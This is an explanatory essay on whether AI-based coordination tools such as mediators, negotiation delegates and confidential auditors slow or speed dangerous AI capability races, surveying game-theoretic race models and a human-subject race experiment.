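# Does AI that helps groups decide and cooperate slow dangerous technology races or speed them up?

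## What coordination tools are and why they might slow or speed a race

A coordination tool is software or an institution that helps several parties find an agreement, make it binding or check that everyone keeps it. Treaties, arbitration panels and weapons inspectorates are familiar examples. AI makes new tools possible because an AI system can read more documents than any human mediator, talk with hundreds of people at once and, if its builders secure it well enough, examine a secret without passing it on. Some researchers hope rivals could use such tools to practise restraint, which means developing a technology more slowly or less far than they could. But people could also use them to compete harder, or to make deals that hurt everyone else.

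A capability race is a competition to be first or furthest ahead in a powerful technology, in which competitors sacrifice safety for speed. Unlike ordinary competition, which is also fast but mostly welcome, a capability race is dangerous because care takes time, the prize for coming first is large, and the damage from an accident spreads beyond whoever caused it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the policy research organisation RAND, models this shared damage between two countries trying to build AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. If either country speeds up by cutting back on safety work, both suffer the same harm. So a careful country gives up part of its chance of winning and still faces the danger its rival creates.

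In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examined a race for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They started from the premise used to justify racing, that superintelligence would let its owner defeat even a nuclear power. If so, that power has a reason to attack the project before it finishes. A system that strong would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and racing leaves less time to develop ways to control it. Even an obedient system would give its operators so much power at home that democratic checks might not survive. The paper does not establish the premise, but it argues that anyone who accepts it should fear the race as well as want to win it.

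### What the tools do

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes most of these coordination tools. Some exist in early form, while others are beyond what anyone can build yet.

In AI facilitation, a system holds short private conversations with each member of a group of three to three hundred people. It maps where they agree and disagree, drafts a proposal, collects objections and redrafts until the proposal has as much support as it is likely to get. An AI mediator called the Habermas Machine did a version of this in 2024.

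In negotiation by AI delegates, each party has an AI agent that learns what the party wants and asks questions when something important is unclear. The delegates then talk through a neutral mediator that can receive private information from every side without leaking it. Suppose a company would accept a six-month delay if its rival accepted one too, but does not want to admit that its own project is late. A mediator that knows both facts could propose the delay without revealing the reason. But a party will sometimes benefit from lying to the mediator. Forethought accepts that bargaining theorems rule out a perfect fix, and hopes for designs in which lies rarely help or the liar cannot easily tell when they would. It also says that high-stakes talks would need security that does not exist today.

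Arbitration settles disputes that arise after a deal is made. Many deals never happen because a dispute over them would cost too much to settle. Under Forethought's scheme, the parties agree beforehand to send disputes to an AI adjudicator, which reads the contract, gathers records, hears each side and publishes its reasons. It could also release money held in escrow, and the loser could pay for a human review. Present systems are poor at weighing conflicting evidence about events in the physical world, so AI arbitration would probably be used first for disputes over purely digital dealings.

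Forecasting helps with agreement less directly. Rivals who disagree about how dangerous a technology is will struggle to agree on limits on it. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that a forecasting system with a strong track record could bring their expectations closer if both sides trusted it. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes a tool that would answer questions about the future as easily as a search engine, with probabilities as good as those of the best human forecasters.

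Confidential monitoring is the tool that matters most for rivals who do not trust each other. It would let organisation A prove something to organisation B without showing B its files. The two would jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor would go through A's data, ask for anything that seems to be missing, and write a report for both organisations with its conclusions, how good its access was and any attempt to mislead it. It would then delete the data. This would provide verification, which is evidence about a party's conduct that the other parties can trust. Confidential monitoring is also the hardest of these tools to build, because the auditor may face an organisation that forges its own records, perhaps with AI.

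### Two games that look alike

What each side gains by cheating determines whether talk is enough or rivals need an auditor and a penalty. Two small games show the difference. In both, companies A and B each choose to restrain or race. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher numbers are better.

The prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950:

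| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt, which takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only one payoff has changed. A lone racer gets 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the stag hunt.

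In the stag hunt, A does best by restraining if it expects B to restrain, since 3 beats 2, and by racing if it expects B to race, since 1 beats 0. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on how confident each side is that the other will restrain. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *q*, restraint gives A an average of 3*q*, and racing gives 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Restraint is therefore better whenever *q* is above one half. A conversation, a public promise or a mediator's proposal can bring about restraint if it raises each side's confidence above that level. A promise is believable here because a party that expects the other to keep its word has no reason to break its own. But two sides that both want restraint can still end up racing if each is only 40 per cent sure that the other will restrain.

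In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice for either company, because racing earns one point more whatever the other does. Company A gets 4 instead of 3 if B restrains, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. Both companies can sincerely agree that 3 each is better than 1 each and still race. To prevent this, something has to change the payoffs, such as a monitor that catches some racers and a penalty for those caught. Restraint becomes the better choice once the penalty times the probability of being caught exceeds one point. A penalty of 2 is enough if the monitor catches more than half of all breaches, and a penalty of 10 is enough if it catches more than one in ten.

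Repeated play can stand in for a formal penalty. Suppose the companies meet round after round, and each restrains until the other races, then races for ever. Let *d* be the weight a company puts on the next round compared with this one. Steady restraint is worth 3/(1 − *d*), while cheating, which brings 4 once and 1 in every later round, is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating if *d* is at least one third. If the detection lag, the time between a breach and its discovery, grows by one round, the cheat collects 4 twice and the required weight rises to about 0.58. Companies therefore still need monitoring, because they cannot punish a breach they have not noticed.

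Cooperation is also harder to sustain when a race can end. If both players know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by cheating in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Abraham and colleagues model the new AI's arrival as an event that could end the game in any round. In their model, cooperation is easiest to sustain when arrival in any given round is unlikely and when steady development brings greater benefits along the way than a mutual sprint. If the model is right, the threat of future punishment weakens as the finish gets closer.

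### Which game is the AI race?

People who think restraint is hopeless are usually thinking of the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out that view in order to reject it, and Katzke and Futerman call the race a "trust dilemma", which is another name for the stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues give the condition that separates the two games. Let A be the value of coming first, B the value of coming second, *c* the shared harm from a reckless race, and *x* the careful country's chance of winning against a rival that speeds up. A country that speeds up alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) and suffers *c*. If A is 10, B is 2 and *x* is a quarter, the gain is 2, so the countries face a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is below 2 and a coordination game like the stag hunt when *c* is above 2. In both cases, a country whose rival is racing does best to race too, because in this model one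 reckless country already creates all the danger.

A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reaches a similar dividing line with different payoffs. The writer Hunter Ash had argued that deterrence cannot work for AI unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent. On the post's assumptions, the threshold depends on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good victory is. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of losing control exceeds 10 per cent, however bad it would be to lose to the rival. A commenter objected that victory might be worth far more than this allows, for instance to a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing, which would raise the threshold. The objection is fair, since nobody has measured these payoffs.

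The race may not fit either game. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that choose between a pause and a race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. For some values of the gap between the states and the cost of losing control, the leader prefers to pause but the laggard prefers to race, so the leader's willingness to pause is not enough to prevent a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two reckless players earn more in each round than two careful ones. Over the whole race, two players who are always careful expect 59 points each, while two who are always reckless each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual care is better only if the risk of disaster is above roughly 13 per cent. Below that, the players have no shared interest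 in restraint for a coordination tool to find.

In all these models, the players' beliefs about the danger help determine which game they are in. A trusted forecast of serious danger could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and one of low danger could turn it back.

### The case for restraint

Forethought and the careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, make overlapping general arguments for building these tools.

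The argument for coordination tools starts from the premise that advanced AI could compress a century of progress into a decade. Governments and companies would then face larger decisions and have months, rather than years, to make them. 80,000 Hours holds that most harmful decisions come from misjudging the facts or failing to coordinate, and few from malice. It cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that leaders often go to war over disputes they could have settled with smaller losses because they cannot share information or make reliable commitments. Forethought applies this to AI developers, arguing that competitive pressure will probably drive them forward as fast as possible unless they coordinate, and that coordination makes them much more likely to choose caution if caution is the rational choice for the group.

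The next claim is that AI can supply what is missing, by testing vast numbers of possible deals and by checking compliance without exposing secrets. Timing matters because the market will build many of these tools anyway, but may build them too late. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the mRNA technology behind some Covid-19 vaccines, which scientists had proven by the mid-2000s but which reached the public only at the end of 2020. A verification tool could make an agreement possible if it arrives a few months before a dangerous AI system, but not if it arrives a few months after. Building such a tool also doesn't require a rival's permission, whereas slowing a technology down usually takes wide consent.

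The last premise is that the tools will do more good than harm. 80,000 Hours bases this on the rule of thumb that people mostly mean well, so helping them understand the world and work together usually turns out well. This is the weakest step when applied to a race, because a prisoner's dilemma doesn't require bad intentions. Each side may sincerely believe that its own victory is best for the world, and a side that believes this will use a better forecast to try to win. Forethought relies less on good intentions. It calls for "defense-favoured" tools, meaning versions chosen carefully and built with the possible harms in mind, but it admits that it does not yet know which versions those are.

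The two organisations also differ on how much effort this deserves. Forethought wrote in 2025 that perhaps 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should focus on AI applications of this protective kind, which also include automated safety research. 80,000 Hours would like to see a few hundred people working on decision-making tools and warns that some of the work could do harm, partly because it might speed up AI progress in general.

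### Four ways the tools could backfire

More transparency lets rivals learn more, or learn sooner, about each other's capabilities or conduct, which could show them that they are nearly level. Roussel and colleagues found that a race is most likely to be the only stable outcome near parity, where the temptation to cut corners peaks. They also credit Stuart Armstrong and others with the earlier finding that teams who know too much about a rival's progress may skimp on safety. An auditor that reports only whether a party is keeping to the agreed limit helps restraint, but one that also reveals how close that party is to a breakthrough may undermine it, so the effect depends heavily on which questions the parties choose. Forecasting tools are harder to restrict. Forethought also proposes AI that gathers intelligence from public sources, which a company could use to study a competitor without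 asking anyone's permission.

Better tools could also strengthen each side's own effort. A laboratory that settles internal arguments quickly and forecasts which experiments will succeed works faster. If both rivals improve equally, neither gains ground, but both reach the dangerous stage sooner. The order in which the tools arrive makes this worse. Forethought expects businesses to adopt facilitation, negotiation and arbitration tools quickly, because they save money, and expects diplomats to be slower. Confidential monitoring may need public or charitable funding, since it is costly to develop and its benefits spread widely. Companies could therefore have the tools that speed up their own work well before they have the one that lets them check on each other, which is the reverse of the order that would help them escape the prisoner's dilemma.

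An agreement that works may still displace the competition, with the parties keeping to the limit and putting their effort into whatever it leaves unrestricted. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model combines developing advanced AI with spreading it through the economy, although countries may pursue these separately, with the United States perhaps keener on frontier models and China on wide adoption. A limit on frontier models would leave countries free to compete on adoption. Displacement can be acceptable. Katzke and Futerman would be content if the United States gave up a superintelligence project but kept seeking a general technological lead. The agreement would be a bad one if, say, a cap on the computing power used to train a model led developers to get the same dangerous abilities from smaller models, which inspectors would find harder to detect.

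Collusion is cooperation among some parties that harms those left out. Forethought lists several such risks from coordination tools: AI companies colluding against the rest of society, price-fixing, crime rings and small groups plotting a coup. Small cliques already organise more easily than large publics, and tools that keep their talks secret would help them most. Forethought also worries that automated deal-making could weaken the social habits that reward decent behaviour. In its earlier essay, Forethought warned that if tools make commitments binding, parties might race to extort one another with credible threats, or humanity might lock in choices before it is wise enough to make them.

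Forethought replies that the benefits are very large, that society can use the same tools to organise against abuse, and that someone will build them regardless. The last point is a better argument for steering the tools' development than for speeding it up. 80,000 Hours hopes that wide access will keep any single group from gaining a dangerous lead, and cites a warning from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin argued that even if it would be best for everyone to coordinate with everyone, each step towards more coordination is not necessarily an improvement. For example, it may not be an improvement if two companies learn to coordinate before their customers, workers and regulators do.

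### Slower, safer and fairer

Arguments about these tools often conflate three results that can occur separately. A race is slower if capabilities advance less in a given time, safer if the chance of disaster falls, and fairer if people other than the competitors share in the benefits and have a say in what gets built.

Slowing a race does not necessarily make it safer. Abraham and colleagues assume that speed brings danger and say that their results could change if it does not. Rivals who agree to a year's delay gain little safety if they spend the year on marketing. Pacing would help, meaning that capabilities advance no faster than the means of keeping them safe. This depends on safety work as much as on time. A race can also become safer without slowing down, for example if competitors share a method that prevents accidents.

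Fairness is even easier to overlook, because the tables above show only what A and B receive, so a cartel looks the same as restraint. Two firms would each like to undercut the other, but both do better if neither does. Good monitoring and a credible penalty hold them to that bargain, which gives each firm 3 points at their customers' expense. Katzke and Futerman's third danger also concerns fairness, since a government that builds superintelligence without an accident and keeps it under control may still end up with power that its own citizens cannot check.

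## When rivals learn how close they are: race models and an experiment

The warning that transparency can make a race more dangerous goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that was published in a journal in 2016. Several later models build on it, and some give the opposite result.

### A race that the best score always wins

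Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

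A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Abandoning safety gains a team at most one point, so cutting corners can decide many races when μ is 1 but few when μ is 10.

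Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium for three states of knowledge. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

If teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, they all choose the same safety level *s*. A team might know its budget and staff but not its capability, because it doesn't know how hard the problem is. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *e* × *s*. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). With two teams, an enmity *e* of 1 and a μ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half.

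If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams choose more safety than weak ones. A strong team will probably win and can give up some of its advantage to take precautions, while a weak team has little chance of winning unless it skimps on safety. Disasters happen mainly when all the teams are weak, because otherwise a strong and careful team wins.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the gap between the top two determines the risk. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.2. The runner-up prefers that nearly one-in-five chance of success to certain defeat. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the runner-up could overtake only by giving up safety altogether. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by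 enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which is perfectly safe, so the leader takes almost no precautions when a rival is very close.

For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **μ = 1, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **μ = 2, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **μ = 1, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

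Complete ignorance is safest in every row but hardest to bring about, because teams cannot forget what they know about themselves. A coordination tool that reveals capabilities is more likely to move rivals from the middle column to the last one, which can make the race safer or more dangerous. Publicity increases the danger when skill matters a lot and enmity is high. As μ rises, the chance that two teams are both weak shrinks with the square of μ, but the chance that they are close together shrinks only in proportion to μ, so the danger lasts longer in an open race. When enmity and μ are both low, publicity makes the race safer because it stops weak teams from gambling against rivals they have no need to fear. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

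### When luck can beat a lead

In that model even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states compete for a powerful military technology. As before, each has a capability between 0 and μ, chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and has a performance equal to capability minus safety. The payoffs are also the same. If *P* is a state's chance of winning, *s* its safety level and *r* its rival's safety level, it expects

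*P* × *s* + (1 − *P*) × *r* × (1 − *e*).

The chance of winning follows a logistic curve. A state whose performance is better by *g* wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*mg*)).

Here *m* is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When *m* is 0, each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning, whatever its performance. A performance gap of 0.2 gives the leader a 55 per cent chance when *m* is 1, 77 per cent when it is 6 and 98 per cent when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

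Decisiveness tends to be low in a new field, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a technology improves on an existing one or is close to completion. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that it rose during the wartime atomic bomb project, as physicists became surer that a bomb was possible. Higher decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because giving up the same amount of safety improves a state's chances of winning by more. Roussel and colleagues found something similar when they modelled a pause. If neither state is sure that anyone can build superintelligence, neither can count on winning a sprint, so pausing is rational under a wider range of conditions.

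The three information conditions are the same as before. When neither state knows any capabilities, both choose the same safety level. When each knows only its own, more capable states choose higher safety levels. When both capabilities are public, each state bases its choice on the gap between them. Disclosure leads states to choose more safety if they find they are far apart, because the laggard has little to gain from cutting corners and the leader has little to fear. If they find they are close, they cut safety to get ahead.

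Solved for public capabilities and an enmity of 0.9, the model gives a higher risk of disaster when the states are level than when one leads by half a point of capability. At a decisiveness of 5, the risk is 56 per cent if they are level and 41 per cent if one leads. At a decisiveness of 20, the risks are 89 and 54 per cent.

Before disclosure, nobody knows which of these situations the states are in, so a policy of openness has to be judged by its average effect across them. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. This is because rivals who know they are level cut corners when a tiny lead matters a lot, and they quickly become more careful as luck makes it matter less. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's strength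 expects to be well behind, so a little more luck hardly changes its prospects and it keeps cutting corners.

High decisiveness makes publicity harmful only if enmity is also high and capabilities vary widely enough. In the last row of the table above, the better score always wins, yet publicity lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent. The harm can also be small. At the simulation's enmity and μ, the formulas for unlimited decisiveness give a risk of about 49 per cent whether capabilities are public or private. As the three researchers admit, decisiveness is difficult to quantify, so a government could not easily tell which side of the threshold it is on.

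The researchers illustrate the model with historical races. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and showed that it was slightly ahead. The United States then rushed its own launches, failing in December and succeeding in January. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. Both cases fit the prediction that close rivals are safer when they cannot see each other's progress, but the researchers chose them as illustrations. Sputnik also hurt American prestige, so the closeness of the race may not explain the whole reaction.

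### Laggards who gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that helping a laggard catch up can make a race safer, so level rivals are not always the most dangerous. In its model, states decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so a closer race is more dangerous. If the rivals are bitter enemies and the laggard is not far behind, it will cut corners for a chance to win, and helping it catch up lowers the shared risk.

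A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it waits, and that a disaster would do it 1 unit of harm and losing would do it 0.9. Deploying now gives it a 50 per cent chance of winning, a 20 per cent chance of disaster and a 30 per cent chance of failing without disaster and then losing. The expected harm from deploying is 0.47, compared with 0.9 from waiting, so deploying is better. If losing did only 0.2 units of harm, the expected harm from deploying would be 0.26 and waiting would be better. Waiting would also be better if losing did 0.9 units of harm but the chance of winning were only 1 per cent and the chance of disaster were still 20 per cent.

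So the argument that rivals relax when they learn they are far apart holds if the laggard has no realistic chance of winning. A hostile laggard with some chance may respond to the same news by taking bigger risks. A tool that shows each side its position would therefore need to be paired with a reason for the laggard to stay patient, such as a share in the benefits.

Stafford and colleagues also warn about sharing safety methods. If rivals are avoiding the most dangerous version of a technology, making that version somewhat safer may persuade them to use it. This risk compensation can cancel part of the improvement or even leave everyone in more danger.

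### An experiment with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave in such a race. The researchers recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. In each round, the players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6.

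The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the pair's group.

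From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups. The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered before collecting it: that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and that a player's general taste for gambling would affect their choices. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and its players differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect.

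The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after their predictions had failed. Players responded most clearly to what their opponent had just done. If a player had chosen Safe in the previous round, an Unsafe move by the opponent in that round multiplied the odds that the player would now choose Unsafe by about 1.9, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent. When the researchers gave each pair its own baseline, as they had planned in advance, the multiplier was only about 1.3, just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs that tended to choose Unsafe throughout.

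The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. If the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices, the effect is no longer significant. After a player's own Unsafe move, the effect reversed, and players who were ahead became slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment is a reason to study whether fear of falling behind drives unsafe choices, but it is not strong evidence that it does.

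The experiment did not compare openness with secrecy either, since every player could see the opponent's moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. It also had no shared disaster, and only a winner could suffer a setback. In the 90 per cent group, a player could therefore benefit from staying slightly behind and letting the opponent take the risk.

The copying is still relevant to coordination tools because players were also more likely to return to Safe after their opponent had played Safe. Information about a rival's conduct can spread caution as well as recklessness. The models above are about capability, and they leave out this effect because their players cannot respond to what a rival has done.

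### One choice, two rivals and no deal

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side chooses its safety level once. In a repeated game, the threat of a response works only if each side can see what the other does. Models of rivals who react to each other over time can therefore favour openness. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites one by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

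Adding competitors usually raises the risk of disaster. In the race with a μ of 2 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 0 to 60 per cent when teams know nothing, from 33 to 67 per cent when they know only their own capability, and from 42 to 67 per cent when capabilities are public. The exception is a race in which teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a larger field is more likely to include a strong and careful winner. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to be worse off if they reach artificial general intelligence.

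The basic models also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this assumption by letting the loser's precautions affect the risk too, as they would if both states ran dangerous tests. The risk rose whatever the states knew, because each state's caution still set it back just as much in the race but brought it less of the benefit.

Leaving deals out of a race model matters most when the model is used to study coordination tools. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a deal to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Every firm promises to give a share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes, and the promises take effect only if every firm signs. Losing then hurts less, because some of the winner's profits go to causes the losers also care about.

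Pledging part of the windfall has the same effect as reducing enmity. If firms pledge a share τ, enmity is multiplied by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*), where *w* is how bad they consider the donations on a scale where a disaster is 1. If firms pledge half their windfall and *w* is 0.2, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.56. With two firms, public capabilities and a μ of 2, the risk of disaster falls from 42 to 25 per cent.

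Bova and colleagues found that making capabilities public often widens the range of pledges that every firm would accept, and that firms rarely want to withdraw once they learn where they stand. So although disclosure raises the danger when there is no deal, it may also make a deal easier to reach. Enforcing the deal would be difficult, because a firm that had won the race might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

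Finally, these models fix what each side knows, whereas real laboratories choose what to reveal. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, modelled a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish a warning. His example is an April 2026 announcement by the AI company Anthropic that an unreleased model had found serious flaws in widely used software. Such a warning helps people repair the software, but it also suggests to competitors that the laboratory is ahead. Advanced laboratories lose most if a rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often, and a sensible rival takes this into account when interpreting a warning.

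Paying laboratories to report dangerous findings can make their rivals more likely to speed up. Suppose 60 per cent of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, a rival speeds up if it is more than 40 per cent sure that the sender of a warning is advanced, and a rival's sprint harms an advanced laboratory twice as much as a less advanced one. For one set of rewards, half of all warnings make the rival speed up. Raising the rewards by half increases the number of warnings by half, but three-quarters of them now make the rival speed up. The share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories stays at 40 per cent, so a regulator who looked only at the reports would not notice the problem.

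Ding found that adding a narrower confidential channel alongside public warnings can make each public warning much less likely to provoke a rival. He also found that voluntary warnings lower the overall risk of an accident if a laboratory's only reward for warning is preventing that accident, because it then warns only when the benefit outweighs the danger from a faster rival. Outside payments can remove that safeguard, because a laboratory may then warn for the money even when the danger outweighs the benefit.

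## When rivals can see each other slow down: models of mutual restraint

When one competitor slows down, the other can try to get ahead or slow down too. In models where rivals can watch and respond to each other, the outcome depends heavily on how soon each learns what the other has done.

### Stopping for good

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, modelled two firms that advance at the same steady speed until they stop, and cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, depends on how far the leader has advanced and drops to zero once both firms have stopped.

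To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose each month of development raises a firm's profits by 5 per cent, and each month of its rival's development lowers them by 3 per cent. The hazard starts at 1 per cent a month and doubles every year. A firm whose rival has stopped will keep developing until the hazard reaches 5 per cent, after about 28 months, because until then another month adds more to its future profits than it puts at risk.

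If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point. Suppose both are still developing at 28 months. Firm A knows that if it stops, B will stop too, because B no longer gains by going on alone. A can therefore end the danger without falling behind. Fudenberg and Koh proved that the race does not go past this point in any equilibrium. The argument also works for more than two firms, since each firm that stops can count on the rest to follow.

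Perfect observation limits the race, but the ceiling can still be very dangerous and higher than either firm would prefer. In the example, both firms would do best to stop together after 12 months, when the hazard reaches 2 per cent, because joint progress adds only 2 per cent a month to each firm's profits. The accumulated chance of disaster would then be 16 per cent, compared with 50 per cent at 28 months. But a firm that stopped alone after 12 months would give its rival a 16-month lead, so both carry on.

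### When news of a stop travels slowly

Next, Fudenberg and Koh assumed that news of a stop arrives after a random detection lag. If A stops first, its technology stays where it is while B, unaware, keeps gaining ground and the danger continues. A benefits from stopping only if B learns of it before a disaster happens. When news is slow enough, endless racing is an equilibrium, because each firm does better to race if its rival will keep racing until it hears of a stop. Disaster is then certain to happen eventually. Endless racing is not inevitable, though, because there are also equilibria in which both firms stop.

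The paper gives a formula for a simple case. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own technology and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, the hazard is a constant λ, and the firm discounts future profits at rate *r*. Endless racing is an equilibrium if the average detection lag is longer than

(λ − α + β) / (*r*α).

If α is 0.5, β is 0.25, λ is 1 and *r* is 0.1, the limit on the lag is 15 time units, although a race would end in disaster after 1 unit on average. With a lag that long, the news has only a one in 16 chance of reaching the rival before disaster, but stopping is still worth trying because a safe future is worth 8.5 times as much as the race. The limit is shorter when the race is less dangerous. At a hazard of 0.6, for example, it is 7 units.

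If news arrives faster than this, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second and keep the small lead it gains in the meantime. Both may therefore continue past the ceiling for a while, each waiting for the other to stop. The lead lasts only as long as the news takes to arrive, so when news is fast, holding out for long isn't worth the danger. The limit on how far the race can overshoot the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in news.

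### Why faster detection can backfire

All this assumes that a rival will respond to the news. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy" type that never stops, whatever it learns. Trust is the probability each firm assigns to its rival being rational, meaning that the rival would stop once it knew the firm had stopped.

The outcomes fall into three ranges of trust, with boundaries at about 9 and 17 per cent for the numbers above and an average lag of 2 time units. Below 9 per cent, no firm ever stops in any equilibrium. Between 9 and 17 per cent, rational firms will stop at once if they expect each other to, but otherwise neither will stop first, so endless racing is also possible. Above 17 per cent, a firm does better by stopping first, even against a rival that will race until it learns of the stop. Endless racing between two rational firms then becomes less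 likely as trust rises, with a probability of at most about 4 per cent at 50 per cent trust.

Faster detection moves the two boundaries in opposite directions. The table shows what each plan is worth to a rational firm that thinks there is an 8.3 per cent chance that its rival is rational. The values come from the paper's formulas and are per unit of current profit. Those for the first two plans assume that a rational rival is stopping now, and those for the last two assume that it will race until it learns of a stop.

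| Average lag | Stop now too | Wait for news, then stop | Stop first | Race for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3.3** | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| **1** | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| **0.5** | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When the lag is 3.3, two rational firms can stop together, because stopping now is worth more than waiting to check. When it is 1, checking is quick enough that each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops and the race never ends. When the lag is 0.5, it is worthwhile for a firm to stop first, because a rational rival will follow quickly. At this level of trust, better monitoring rules out a joint stop once the lag falls below about 2.3, and stopping becomes possible again only below about 0.56.

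With these numbers, the trap exists only if each firm thinks its rival has roughly a 7 to 12 per cent chance of being rational. If those beliefs are accurate, both firms are rational less than 2 per cent of the time, and disaster is almost certain at any lag because one crazy firm can cause it alone. The trap therefore matters most for rivals who distrust each other more than they should. For them, a modest improvement in monitoring could do harm unless something else also raises trust.

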